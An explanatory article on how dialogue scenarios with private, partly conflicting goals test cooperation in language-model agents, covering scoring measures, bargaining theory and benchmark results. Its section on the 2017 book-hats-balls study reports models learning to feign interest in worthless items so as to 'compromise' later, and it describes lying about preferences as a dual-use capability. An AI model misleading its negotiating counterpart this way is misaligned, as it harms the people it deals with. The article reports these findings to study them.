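# Dialogue scenarios with partly conflicting private goals as tests of cooperation in language-model agents

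## How a dialogue with two private goals tests cooperation

A language-model agent is a text-writing program that carries out tasks such as buying, booking, bargaining or corresponding, usually for a person or organisation, called its principal. These agents increasingly deal with one another. Their principals often both stand to gain from an agreement but want different terms, as a buyer and a seller do, and researchers want to know in advance how the agents will behave when that happens. To find out, researchers often stage a conversation. They write a situation with two roles, assign each role to an agent, give each agent an objective that the other cannot see, and let the two talk until they reach an agreement or give up. They then score the result and use the score to judge how cooperative the agents are.

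Most of the difficulty in these tests comes from interpreting the results, because "cooperation" can mean several things, and a pair of agents can do well by one definition while failing badly by another.

### The parts of a scenario

Both agents start from a shared context, a text describing what is under discussion and the rules. Each has a role, such as recruiter or job candidate, and a private goal, which is an objective or set of values that its counterpart (the other party) cannot see. The agents take turns sending messages until a rule ends the conversation, and a scoring rule then converts the result into numbers. One complete conversation is called an episode.

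*Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue* (Yarats and Lewis, 2018) gives a compact formal version. Each agent has a value function that assigns zero or more points to every possible agreement, and it sees only its own. The agents exchange messages until one of them ends the dialogue. Each then separately enters the agreement it believes they reached. If the two entries are compatible, each agent receives the points that its own value function assigns; otherwise, both get nothing. Because the agents make their entries separately, friendly messages earn no points unless both agents understood the agreement the same way.

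Benchmarks implement this setup differently. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) adapts exercises from business-school negotiation courses. Two parties exchange free-form messages for up to six rounds about terms such as salary, date and location, and each side's payoff from walking away is also private. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the second agent with a simulated buyer or seller whose hidden values and decision rules the evaluator knows in full, so that the evaluator can trace differences in results to the agent under test. In SOTOPIA, a benchmark of role-played social situations, each private goal is stated in a sentence, with no table of points.

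Results also depend on the partner, which is a copy of the same model in self-play and a different model in cross-play. Zhu and colleagues use self-play, which they call mirror-play, to see how much value two copies of a model create together, and cross-play to rank models against each other. A model may do well in self-play partly because its copy shares habits that a different model would not have.

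### Why researchers chose conversation

Cooperation can also be tested with abstract games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score lower if both defect than if both cooperate. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Tilli acknowledges that results from such games are easy to classify but doubts that they reveal much about real interactions. The games are very simple, changing the cover story can change a model's choices even when the underlying game stays the same, and the models' training data probably includes these games. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports differences in strategic disposition between models but leaves open whether those dispositions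 carry over to natural-language interaction with real stakes.

Payoff matrices also leave out much of what makes bargaining hard. They usually show each player exactly what the other stands to gain. In a conversation with private goals, an agent has to find that out, decide how much to reveal about itself, and get the other party to believe what it says. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) favored negotiation as an AI task because it requires both language and reasoning, and success is easy to measure. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) isolates what conversation contributes by comparing bargaining in natural language with an exchange of offers alone.

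Tilli acknowledges that the more complex a scenario is, the harder it becomes to interpret a result and to separate cooperativeness from general reasoning ability. Weak agents are especially easy to misread, because an agent that pursues its goal incompetently may look accommodating. An observer may then be reassured by behaviour that will disappear once the agent becomes more capable.

### Mixed motives and the terms of bargaining

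*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) defines a problem of cooperation as one in which agents could improve their joint welfare but cannot easily do so. Whether such a problem exists depends on how the parties' interests relate. Parties with purely common interests benefit from the same outcomes. In pure conflict, such as a game between two chess programs, one party's gain always comes with the other's loss, so they have nothing to cooperate about. A mixed-motive scenario lies between these: the parties gain from agreeing but want different agreements.

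Most strategic situations mix shared and conflicting interests. Dafoe and colleagues cite a catalogue of the simplest games, which have two players and two options each. There are 144 such games when they are distinguished only by how the players rank the outcomes, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Machine learning had nonetheless won much of its fame in chess, go and two-player poker, where the players' interests are entirely opposed. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, also expect most real strategic encounters between AI agents to involve mixed motives, even when the agents serve their users faithfully, because the users have different interests.

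*LLM Rationalis?* describes a sale in which the seller will accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer will pay no more than $235,000. These limits are their reservation values, the worst terms each would accept rather than walk away. The bargaining zone is the set of terms that both prefer to no deal, here the prices between the two limits. The surplus is the total gain from a deal compared with no deal, here $10,000 at any price in the zone. For example, the seller gains $7,000 and the buyer $3,000 at a price of $232,000, while the seller gains $1,000 and the buyer $9,000 at $226,000.

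If the two sides trade, the price only divides a fixed sum between them. Negotiation teachers call this claiming value, as opposed to creating it. The zone can also be empty. If the buyer's limit were $220,000, no price would suit both sides, and they should part without a deal. Because each limit is private, neither side knows at the outset whether a zone exists. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) includes this uncertainty in its definition of the game.

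### One book, two hats and three balls

When agents have several things to settle, the size of the surplus depends on the agreement they reach. For example, in a scenario of the form that *Deal or No Deal?* introduced, two agents must divide one book, two hats and three balls. Agent A values the book at 4 points, each hat at 3 and each ball at 0. Agent B values the book at 1, each hat at 0 and each ball at 3. The full set is worth 10 points to each agent, and both score 0 if they reach no deal.

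Suppose A and B talk politely and each takes a mix of items. A gets the book, a hat and a ball, and B gets a hat and two balls. A scores 4 + 3 + 0 = 7 and B scores 0 + 6 = 6. Each scores more than half of their possible maximum, neither bullied the other, and a reader of the transcript would probably call the exchange cooperative.

The friendly deal was also wasteful, because A holds a ball that is worthless to A and B holds a hat that is worthless to B. If they swapped, A would have the book and both hats for 10 points, and B would have all three balls for 9. Neither side would lose points, and the total would rise from 13 to 19. The friendly deal therefore missed 6 points, almost a third of what was available.

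A deal is Pareto-optimal when no change could improve it for one party without making it worse for the other. The 7–6 split is not Pareto-optimal. Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" for any outcome in a mixed-motive setting that isn't, which puts the friendly split in the same broad category as lawsuits and wars. This usage is odd, and they acknowledge that others use the word more narrowly, but it prevents a deal from counting as a success just because the dialogue was pleasant.

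There are 24 ways to divide these six objects. In 17 of them, both agents get more than zero, so both do better than if they walked away. Only two of the 24 are Pareto-optimal. One is the 10–9 deal, and in the other, B gets the book and the balls for 10 points and A gets the hats for 6. That deal totals 16, and A does worse than in the friendly split. Pareto-optimality therefore rules out waste, but it doesn't settle who should get what or guarantee the largest total.

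(Adding A's points to B's assumes that a point means the same to both. In a sale the common unit is money. Here it is a convention of the scenario, which fixes each side's total at 10.)

### Four things that cooperation may mean

In the simplest sense, cooperation means reaching a deal. This definition has some merit, since failing to agree when the bargaining zone is not empty leaves both parties with less than they could have had. But it counts all 17 acceptable divisions equally, and it rewards harmful agreements when the zone is empty, because any deal then leaves someone worse off than walking away. Zhang and colleagues therefore count agreements separately for episodes where a good deal exists and episodes where none does. Zhu and colleagues screened candidate models with a scenario that has no bargaining zone and admitted only those that reliably walked away.

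Creating joint gain is a more demanding standard, and closer to what Dafoe and colleagues had in mind. It distinguishes an outcome worth 13 points from one worth 19, and cooperation from generosity. If A gives B everything, B gets 10 points and A gets 0, which is a lower total than in the friendly split.

Both of these describe the outcome of an episode. The other two meanings describe an agent, and an observer has to infer them.

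Cooperative capability is the ability to find and keep mutually beneficial agreements. Dafoe and colleagues break it down into understanding other agents, communicating with them and making credible commitments, and add institutions, the norms and formal rules that support cooperation from outside. In the book-and-hats scenario, A has to work out that B does not care about hats and believably convey that it does not care about balls itself. At the end, each has to enter the division they agreed on. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) tries to estimate such abilities statistically from an agent's scores across scenarios that make different demands.

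The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities* warns that many of these abilities are dual-use. For example, if B realises that A wants the hats, B can pretend to want them as well, then give them up "reluctantly" in exchange for the book. The result is the 6–10 deal, which is Pareto-optimal even though B reached it by lying.

Disposition is the tendency to cooperate without an instruction to do so. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* distinguishes a capability, which is what a system can do, from a propensity or disposition, which is what it tends to do. It also separates cooperativeness from pure altruism, because few people would deploy an agent that anyone can exploit. The foundation's course page *Cooperative Agents* points out that most users would want an assistant that protects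 their interests in a negotiation. This is part of the reason the field still lacks a settled formal definition of a cooperative agent.

There is some direct evidence that what a model can do differs from what it tends to do. Shah, Kartik and Karkar (2026), in *Capability Is Not Propensity*, wrote ten local disputes, such as a bike-lane redesign, in which a user asks a model for help. Claude models asked outright for a fair compromise scored at the top of the scale. The researchers then had users ask seven models for the sharpest possible framing, with brief caveats and little space for the other side's concerns. Ratings for preserving dissent were 1.67 points lower on a five-point scale than under ordinary open advocacy. This was a small pilot, a language model did the rating, and the models were advising one side rather than bargaining. The results are enough to show that a model's best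 behaviour on request is a poor guide to its behaviour under pressure, but hardly enough to rank models.

Even consistent cooperation does not reveal an agent's motive, because quite different motives can produce the same behaviour, as Perrault and Wilder (2026) argue in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*. They distinguish how much agents want to cooperate from whether they have the means, such as a communication channel or a reputation to protect. They had models allocate credits and tasks between themselves and another model in a simulated economy. GPT Sol 5.6 gave more weight to the other model's credits when the prompt stated that future partners would see its choices, which suggests that it was generous partly for the sake of its reputation. Claude Fable 5.1 was already generous to nearly every counterpart, and publicity made little difference. Perrault and Wilder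 add that a change in framing can alter current models' behaviour dramatically, so these patterns may not be fixed traits.

The book-and-hats scenario has the same problem. We can't infer anything about A's disposition from A's side of the 10–9 deal, because 10 is the most A can get and a purely selfish agent would have wanted it too. B's side is a little more informative, because letting A have the book lowers B's score by one point and raises A's by four. But B may have given way only because A would not settle for less, or because B never thought to ask for the book.

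### Ways of scoring an episode

The common scores differ in which of these meanings they can capture. Applying them to the two deals above makes the differences concrete.

| Score | What it records | The 7–6 deal | The 10–9 deal | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Share of episodes that end in a deal | Counts as a success | Counts as a success | Reaching a deal |
| Wrongful agreement | Share of episodes with an empty bargaining zone that end in a deal anyway | Does not apply | Does not apply | Knowing when to walk away |
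| Share of surplus | One party's part of the total gain | A has 54% | A has 53% | Claiming value |
| Efficiency | Total gain as a share of the largest possible | 68% | 100% | Creating joint gain |
| Pareto-optimality | Whether any costless improvement remains | Fails | Passes | Avoiding waste |
| Rounds taken | Number of turns before the end | Depends on the talk | Depends on the talk | Cost of delay |
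| Goal-completion score | A rating, usually from 0 to 10, of how far an agent achieved its private goal | Depends on the judge | Depends on the judge | Success at one's own goal |

A gets three points more in one deal than in the other, but A's share of the surplus is almost the same in both, so an evaluator who looked only at shares would miss the difference.

Averages can also hide failed negotiations. Zhang and colleagues show that an agent's average share of the available surplus, over episodes where a deal is possible, equals its agreement rate multiplied by its average share when it does agree. An agent that closes every such deal and takes half the surplus scores 0.5, as does one that takes four fifths but closes only five deals in eight. The average doesn't show that the second agent left three of every eight counterparts with nothing. An efficiency figure can also omit delay, so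 *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports efficiency both before and after a discount for the time the agents took.

Unlike the other scores in the table, the goal-completion score depends on an opinion of the conversation. When goals are written in prose and have no value function, the rating usually comes from a judge model, a language model that reads the finished transcript. This lets researchers test situations that can't be reduced to points, such as an apology or a quarrel between flatmates. But no one can compute the best available deal in these situations, so the judge can't measure how far a pleasant compromise falls short of it, as it could if the compromise were worth 13 points and the best deal 19.

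## What bargaining theory lets an observer infer

When goals come with points or prices, an evaluator can compute exactly what gains two agents missed. Whether they reached a deal doesn't by itself show whether they cooperated. Economists have found that two competent traders with private reservation values will sometimes walk away from a deal that would have helped both, and that two traders who care nothing for each other will sometimes divide a surplus equally.

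### Why private information costs deals

Suppose a seller owns an object that a buyer wants. Giving it up costs the seller c, and having it is worth v to the buyer, so c and v are their reservation values. Ideally they would trade whenever v is greater than c, and never otherwise. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no way of bargaining can achieve this under the following conditions:

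- The values c and v are independent. Each party knows its own value but only the probability distribution of the other's.
- Each distribution gives positive probability density to every value in an interval, and the two intervals overlap.
- Both parties are risk neutral, and each one's gain is simply the difference between the price and its own value.
- Both play equilibrium strategies, meaning that neither could do better on average by changing its own behaviour alone.
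- Neither party expects to lose by taking part, whatever its own value turns out to be.
- No outsider adds money, so the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays.

The theorem covers conversations as well as auctions. Suppose the parties have reached an equilibrium in some procedure, with any number of rounds of offers, threats and small talk. A mediator could replace the procedure by asking each party for its value in confidence, working out what each would have done in the original procedure, and carrying out the result. A party that could gain by lying to the mediator could also have gained in the original procedure by acting as though it had a different value, so the parties would not have been in equilibrium. Economists call this the revelation principle, and it lets them rule out every procedure by checking only those in which both parties report honestly.

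Honesty is hard to sustain because a seller who overstates her cost gets a better price in the deals that still go through and loses only marginal deals, which were worth little to her. A mediator could remove the temptation by charging the buyer the seller's reported cost, c, and paying the seller the buyer's reported value, v. Neither trader's report would then affect their own price, but an outsider would have to cover the difference between v and c. If c and v are uniform between 0 and 1, this subsidy averages 1/6, which equals the average surplus from efficient trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no smaller subsidy is enough.

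The condition about intervals matters for benchmark design. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's cost is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is either 0 or 3, each equally likely. A fixed price of 2, which either party may refuse, leads to every worthwhile trade and no others. A benchmark that draws reservation values from a short list may therefore allow selfish agents to be perfectly efficient.

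### A sealed-bid example

The theorem does not determine how much surplus the parties lose. In *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983), Chatterjee and Samuelson analysed a game simple enough that the loss can be calculated. The buyer and the seller each write down a price without seeing the other's. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the average of the two. Otherwise they don't trade.

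Suppose c and v are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. In one equilibrium, called the linear equilibrium, the seller asks 2c/3 + 1/4 and the buyer offers 2v/3 + 1/12.

The buyer's rule balances making more deals against paying more in each. If the seller follows her own rule, her asking price is equally likely to fall anywhere between 1/4 and 11/12. If the buyer raises an offer of b slightly, he gains some deals with sellers who ask just above b, each worth about v − b to him. He also pays half the increase in every deal he would have made anyway, with sellers who ask between 1/4 and b. His best offer is the one at which these effects cancel, v − b = (b − 1/4)/2, which gives b = 2v/3 + 1/12. The same reasoning gives the seller's rule.

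They trade when 2v/3 + 1/12 is at least 2c/3 + 1/4, which simplifies to v ≥ c + 1/4. On a unit square with c along one side and v along the other, the efficient trades fill a triangle with two sides of length 1 and an area of 1/2. The trades that happen fill a triangle with two sides of length 3/4 and an area of 9/32. So the parties trade about 28% of the time instead of 50%.

They lose much less of the surplus, because the deals they miss are those with the smallest gains. A gap of d between v and c has probability density 1 − d, so the possible surplus is the integral of d(1 − d) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6, or 32/192. The lost part is the same integral from 0 to 1/4, which is 5/192. That leaves 27/192, which is 27/32 (about 84%) of the possible surplus.

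Suppose now that 1 stands for $100, and consider three pairs who all follow these rules.

| Seller's cost | Buyer's value | Seller asks | Buyer offers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $60 | $51.67 | $48.33 | No deal, though any price from $40 to $60 would have suited both |
| $20 | $80 | $38.33 | $61.67 | Sale at $50, and each gains $30 |
| $50 | $100 | $58.33 | $75.00 | Sale at $66.67; the seller gains $16.67 and the buyer $33.33 |

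Every trader in the table is purely selfish and uses the same rule as the others in that role, though an observer who knew the values might call these pairs stubborn, fair and generous. Even the seller who ends up with a third of the surplus asked for the price that was best for her, given what she knew.

Across all pairs with a bargaining zone, the agreement rate in this equilibrium is only 9/16, or 56%. According to Myerson and Satterthwaite, no equilibrium of any bargaining game that the parties are free to refuse yields a larger average surplus for these distributions. The ceiling is therefore 27/32 of the available surplus. If many pairs of agents together realise clearly more than that, they are not all selfish, risk-neutral players in equilibrium, though an observer cannot tell from the excess alone which part of that description is wrong.

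Theory sets a maximum for efficiency but no minimum above zero. *Equilibria of the sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (1989) describes infinitely many other equilibria of the same game, with efficiencies ranging from the best possible down to zero. For example, if every seller asks $100 and every buyer offers nothing, nobody trades and nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. If both sides treat $50 as the only possible price, they realise three quarters of the surplus. People seem to avoid the worst equilibria. In the eight laboratory experiments of *The Sealed Bid Mechanism*, subjects captured much of the available gain and bid roughly as the linear equilibrium predicts.

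The ceiling also depends on the distributions, so 27/32 is not a general pass mark. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, the seller's limit for a Craigslist item advertised at $200 ranges from $60 to $90, and the buyer's from $40 to $210. Selling the item at a fixed price of $90 would close eight of every nine worthwhile deals and realise 98% of the surplus. Across that benchmark's whole catalogue, five models from 2025 closed between 86% and 98% of the worthwhile deals as buyers. Such rates alone are weak evidence of cooperation, because a fixed price can close most worthwhile deals without any conversation.

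Inefficiency also persists when the parties can exchange offers over several rounds. In the equilibrium that *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* derives, traders reveal their information gradually, and do so faster when they lose more from delay. A long exchange of rejected offers can therefore be how selfish traders discover whether a deal exists.

### What talk and honesty change

Economists call talk "cheap" when it costs nothing, binds nobody and cannot be verified. Most messages in negotiation benchmarks fit this description. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) explain when such messages can still carry information. In their example, an employer must give a worker either a demanding job or an easy one. If the worker is happiest in the job that suits her ability, she has no reason to lie about her ability, and the employer can believe her. If she wants the demanding job whatever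 her ability, her claim is worthless. If she wants to exaggerate only a little, vague messages can be believable where precise ones are not. But there is always a "babbling" equilibrium too, in which the listener ignores every message and the speaker has no reason to make any of them informative.

A buyer who haggles over one price is close to the worker who always wants the demanding job, since he prefers a lower price whatever the good is worth to him. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser (2026) prove in *Cheap Talk in Bilateral Trade* that when a seller posts a price for one good after any number of messages, talk cannot raise either side's expected payoff. In their example, the buyer may value the good at $100, $50 or $10, and he proposes a code that would tell the seller when to lower her price. Both sides would gain on average if he used the code honestly. But a buyer who values the good at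 $50 gains nothing by using it honestly and $24 on average by sending the wrong word. The seller can foresee this, so she ignores the code and neither side gains.

Adding a second good, or a second feature of the same good, can make talk useful. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser describe a dealer with one car, either red or blue, that cost her $30. Half the buyers will pay up to $40 for their favourite colour and nothing for the other. The rest will pay up to $48 for their favourite and $46 for the other. Without talk, the dealer charges $46 and makes $8 on average, while the average buyer gains $0.50. If buyers first name their favourite colour, she charges $40 when it matches the car and $46 when it doesn't, and no buyer would do better by lying. Her average profit rises to $9 and the average buyer's gain to $2.

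This applies directly to scenarios with several issues, such as the book-and-hats one, where an agent that truthfully reports caring more about hats than balls may be helping itself. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser make a similar point about a job candidate who accepts a modest salary to convince the employer that they want a better title. Frank and friendly messages are therefore poor evidence of goodwill when frankness benefits the speaker. Sometimes a speaker also gives up money to get something else. Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019), in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, found that goods listed online at multiples of $100 drew offers 8–12% lower but were 15–25% more likely to sell. They argue that some sellers use round numbers to signal that they will accept less for a faster sale.

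In the sealed-bid example, talk might help selfish traders reach a better equilibrium, but it could not raise their efficiency above 27/32. People who talk first do exceed this limit. *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games* (Valley, Thompson and colleagues, 2002) found that pairs did so by agreeing on a single price that reflected both their values, and that they were most efficient face to face. *Dyadic Processes of Disclosure and Reciprocity in Bargaining with Communication* (McGinn, Thompson and Bazerman, 2003) reported 98% efficiency with prior talk and attributed it to people disclosing information and reciprocating. Farrell and Rabin had already interpreted an earlier version of this finding as evidence that some people tell the truth even when lying would benefit them.

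If both parties honestly disclose c and v, they can trade whenever v exceeds c and split the difference, which realises all the surplus. But a buyer who knows that sellers always state their true cost can exploit their honesty. His best offer is two thirds of his value, which raises his expected gain by a third. Being able to prove c and v would help. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser cite a model by Mao, Paes Leme and Wang in which both sides can disclose verifiable information and the best protocol achieves fully efficient trade.

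One-sided honesty is just as efficient. If the buyer reveals that the object is worth $80 to him and a selfish seller then names her price, she will ask for $80 whenever her cost is lower. Every worthwhile deal happens, so the pair would earn a perfect efficiency score even though the buyer was naive and the seller took all the gains.

### Five explanations of a generous deal

Suppose an agent willing to accept as little as $50 for an item sells it for $55 to a counterpart who would have paid $100. The seller keeps a tenth of the surplus. Kindness could explain this price, but so could at least four other causes, and an observer cannot tell which is responsible from the final terms alone. Econometricians call this an identification problem. To solve it, the observer needs evidence that would differ depending on the cause.

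An agent that cares about the other party should give up more when its sacrifice does more good. Such an agent can be modelled as maximising its own payoff plus λ times its counterpart's, where λ is 0 for a selfish agent and 1 for one that weighs both equally. A good test of this is a concession in which the agent loses less than its counterpart gains. In the book-and-hats scenario, B loses one point by letting A have the book and A gains four, so B should concede if λ is above 1/4. If the book were worth three points to B, λ would have to be above 3/4. A sale price is a poorer test because each dollar the seller gives up is worth only a dollar to the buyer, so once the deal is secure, any agent with λ below 1 would rather keep the dollar. The evaluator should show the agent both sets of values so that it doesn't have to guess, and vary how much each side loses or gains. Future partners shouldn't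 see the choice, since Perrault and Wilder found that reputation can also make a model generous.

An obedient agent may concede because its prompt instructs it to be fair, flexible or quick. An evaluator can test for this by removing or reversing the instruction without changing the payoffs. The prompt's effect can be very large. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the supply-chain bargaining study, the patience levels stated in the prompt accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how agents split the surplus. Agents may also bargain hard out of obedience. The prompt in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* advises agents to open aggressively and make progressively smaller concessions, so hard bargaining there need not reflect the model's own inclination.

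An evaluator can test for incompetence by telling an agent both limits and asking it to earn as much as possible. An agent that still sells for $55 is bargaining badly. Concessions that don't lead to more deals also suggest incompetence, since a buyer who willingly pays more should at least close more often. In the bilateral-trade tournament, Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer, yet it had both the smallest share of the surplus (24%) and the lowest agreement rate (86%). OpenAI's o3 conceded least and had a 47% share and a 98% agreement rate. Flash was also much less accommodating as a seller, where it kept 58% of the surplus. Its concessions as a buyer therefore look more like weak play in that role than like consideration for others.

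If the transcript shows the seller mentioning its $50 limit in its second message and the buyer's offers dropping straight afterwards, the disclosure probably caused the low price. The evaluator can confirm this by replaying the scenario with numerical offers only, or against a scripted counterpart that ignores what the seller reveals. The seller's motive may still be unclear, since it may have disclosed its limit carelessly or in the hope that its counterpart would reciprocate, as McGinn and colleagues' subjects did. A run in which the counterpart discloses nothing in return would help distinguish the two, because an agent that was counting on reciprocity should become more guarded.

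When a model negotiates with a copy of itself, a shared habit can look like mutual consideration. The two copies may favour the same round number or concede at the same pace, and so meet in the middle without either giving weight to the other's payoff. To check for this, the evaluator should keep the scenario and change the partner. In the bilateral-trade tournament, DeepSeek-V3 split the surplus almost equally with itself, taking 48.5% as buyer and 51.5% as seller, but it kept only about 38% as seller when o3 was the buyer. DeepSeek-V3 evidently could not enforce the even split as a standard of fairness against another model.

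These causes can act together. An agent may reveal its limit because its prompt asks for openness, and then fail to notice that its counterpart is exploiting this. Changing one thing at a time and comparing many episodes is therefore safer than looking for the motive behind a single deal.

### Whether the theory applies to prompted models

The theory behind these benchmarks assumes selfish, rational players with fixed values, which a prompted model may not be. Its reservation value is a sentence in its instructions, and it has no money of its own at stake. It may have learned from human text that splitting the difference is polite. It may also make mistakes. For example, when no bargaining zone existed and o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold below its own limit in 11.5% of episodes. The theorem also assumes that each party knows how the other's value is distributed. Many scenarios leave the agent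 to guess this, and a bad guess alone may lose it the deal.

The theorem does not always hold, even for rational and selfish people. Garratt and Pycia (2014) show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that private information need not prevent efficient trade when a party's gain is not simply the difference between price and value. In a later version, they find that efficient trade becomes possible with enough risk aversion, or with a strong enough effect of wealth on what people will pay. A model scored in dollars may not behave as though only dollars mattered.

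This is a good reason not to use the linear equilibrium to predict a model's bids, but the equilibrium is still a useful reference point because it describes how much agreement selfishness alone can produce. The objection also makes generous deals harder to interpret, since they may result more from the prompt's wording than from a cooperative disposition. Evaluators can reduce these problems by stating the distributions in the prompt, checking that the agent can work out its own payoff from a proposed deal, and repeating the scenario with the same numbers but different cover stories.

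## Negotiations scored by assigned payoffs

When an evaluator gives each agent its values as numbers, a program can score a negotiation from the final terms, and nobody has to judge how well the conversation went. The evaluator still has to choose what to measure, because agreement rate, the agent's own score and the joint gain can rank the same agents differently, even when computed from the same records. A 2017 study is still one of the clearest examples.

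### Dividing books, hats and balls

Lewis and colleagues, who introduced this task, collected 5,808 dialogues over 2,236 scenarios from pairs of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each pair had five to seven objects to divide. A program randomly chose how much each object was worth to each person, ensuring that every object had value to at least one of them and some had value to both. Because of that overlap, they couldn't both score the full 10 points. After ten turns, they could end the negotiation without a deal.

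People agreed in 80.1% of these dialogues and scored 6.0 points on average. In about 23% of their deals, one person could have scored more without lowering the other's score.

Lewis and colleagues then trained small neural networks on the dialogues. The first learned only to imitate them. It predicted each next word from its own values and the conversation so far, and at the end it predicted the division the two sides had agreed on. It wrote fluent English but compromised too readily.

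Later versions were designed to maximise their own points through reinforcement learning, planning, or both. In reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that leads to high scores, the model practised against a fixed copy of the imitation model, because the models drifted away from human English when both kept learning. In planning, the model drafted ten candidate messages before each turn, simulated five ways the conversation might continue after each one, and sent the message with the highest expected score. It could run these simulations because the imitation model had learned to predict both sides' words.

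### How the measures ranked the same models

The researchers then had all four versions negotiate with people, who had been led to believe their partner was human. The last column of the table shows the sum of the two average scores, with failed negotiations counted as zero.

| Model | Agreement rate | Pareto-optimal share of deals | Model's score | Person's score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
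| Imitation | 76.5% | 66.2% | 4.7 | 5.8 | 10.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.3% | 69.1% | 4.3 | 5.0 | 9.3 |
| Imitation with planning | 72.1% | 78.3% | 5.2 | 5.4 | 10.6 |
| Reinforcement learning with planning | 57.2% | 82.4% | 4.6 | 4.2 | 8.8 |

The model that used both methods reached agreement less often than the imitation model (57.2% versus 76.5%), but its Pareto-optimal share was higher (82.4% versus 66.2%). Its own score was almost the same (4.6 versus 4.7), while the average score of the people on the other side was lower (4.2 versus 5.8). An evaluator would therefore call the extra training a failure if they looked only at agreement, a success if they looked only at Pareto-optimality, and almost ineffective if they looked only at the model's own score.

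When the model reached agreement, it scored an average of 8.0 points, compared with 6.2 for the imitation model, while the person's score fell only from 7.6 to 7.1. The average deal was worth 15.1 points to the two sides combined, up from 13.8. But so many more negotiations failed that the average combined score per conversation was lower.

The rise in Pareto-optimality also doesn't show that the model had become better at discovering what its partner wanted. The rise covers only conversations that ended in a deal. As a share of all conversations, Pareto-optimal deals fell from about 51% to 47%. A greedy agent can also reach such deals almost automatically in this task. If it insists on every object that is worth anything to it and hands over the rest, no further swap can help the other party without lowering the agent's own score.

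The imitation model with planning had the best own score of the four, and the two sides' total was as high as without planning, so pursuing points did not have to lower the total. The lower totals seem to have come largely from using the imitation model as the practice partner. The version with both methods reached agreement with the imitation model 94.4% of the time and outscored it 8.3 points to 4.2. It tended to repeat the same demand in new words, which worked on the imitation model, but people often preferred to walk away with nothing. It also tended to open a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then make a counter-offer, which people found frustrating.

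Lewis and colleagues found numerous cases in which a model feigned interest in an item worthless to it so that it could later "compromise" by giving the item up. In one dialogue, the model valued two hats at 5 points each, and four books and a ball at nothing. It first asked for everything except the ball. When the person refused, it asked for just the hats, and the person accepted the rest. The model scored 10, its maximum, and the person scored 6. No other division has a higher total, so the deal was perfect on agreement, the model's own score and joint gain, even though the model's opening request was misleading.

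The models developed this tactic while pursuing points, without being programmed to use it. But a single transcript is weak evidence of a plan to deceive, because a model that simply opened by asking for nearly everything would have written the same messages.

### When almost every negotiation ends in a deal

Current language models have replaced the networks of 2017. They can negotiate from written instructions alone, and they reach agreement so often that the agreement rate may no longer distinguish one model from another.

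In *E-Commerce Bench*, Fan, Shen and colleagues (2026) had 18 models run online shops for a simulated year. Each model started with ¥100,000, could operate up to four shops at once, and had to bargain with suppliers whose costs it could not see. Fixed rules determined every supplier price, concession and acceptance, and a language model only put these into words. In earlier business simulations, language models had played the suppliers, which made the results noisy and left the suppliers open to manipulation.

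The main score was an agent's total assets at the end of the year, which can separate models even if they all close most of their deals. GPT-5.6 Sol finished with an average of ¥1,431,425, while four of the 18 models went bankrupt in some of their runs. But profit over a year depends on much more than negotiation. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked only 16th at avoiding fraudulent suppliers, who made up about a quarter of the market. Claude Opus 4.7 was best at bargaining and at avoiding fraud, yet its profits were middling. All of these measures also concern only the shopkeeper. Rule-based suppliers have no interests for the agent to respect, so this design can test bargaining skill but provides little evidence about disposition.

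In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, language models played a buyer and a seller bargaining over a single contract that fixed a quantity and a total payment. The buyer knew more than the seller about demand for the product. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba took part in 9,840 negotiations, reaching agreement in 98.9% of them and capturing 95.4% of the possible surplus before accounting for delay.

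These figures don't show how much the agents lost by delaying. They took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the equilibrium that the researchers used as a benchmark. The prompts stated that a later deal was worth less, and under that rule the agents lost between 21% and 34% of the possible surplus to delay. The researchers treat this discount as a stress test rather than an estimate of the real loss from delay, which is sensible because programs can exchange offers quickly. More rounds did not always mean worse bargaining. The most capable models took longer than the weakest ones (3.25 rounds against 2.75) but captured more of the surplus before the discount (98.9% against 91.0%).

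The other waste came from deals that lost money for one of the parties. Among the weakest tier of models, 19.2% of negotiations ended in such a deal, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and none for the top tier. Stanford HAI's *the art of the automated negotiation* describes how such a mistake might affect a consumer. In its example, a buyer hopes to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally costs about $1,000, but the agent obtains a "discount" and buys it for $900.

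### How much a score depends on the counterpart

With agreement rates this high, an agent's share of the surplus is more informative than the agreement rate. That share may reflect the agent's ability. Stanford HAI reports that in retail negotiations, buyers with weaker agents tended to pay around 2% more than buyers whose agents matched the seller's. In Project Deal, where Anthropic employees let agents trade their belongings, the more capable agents also got better prices.

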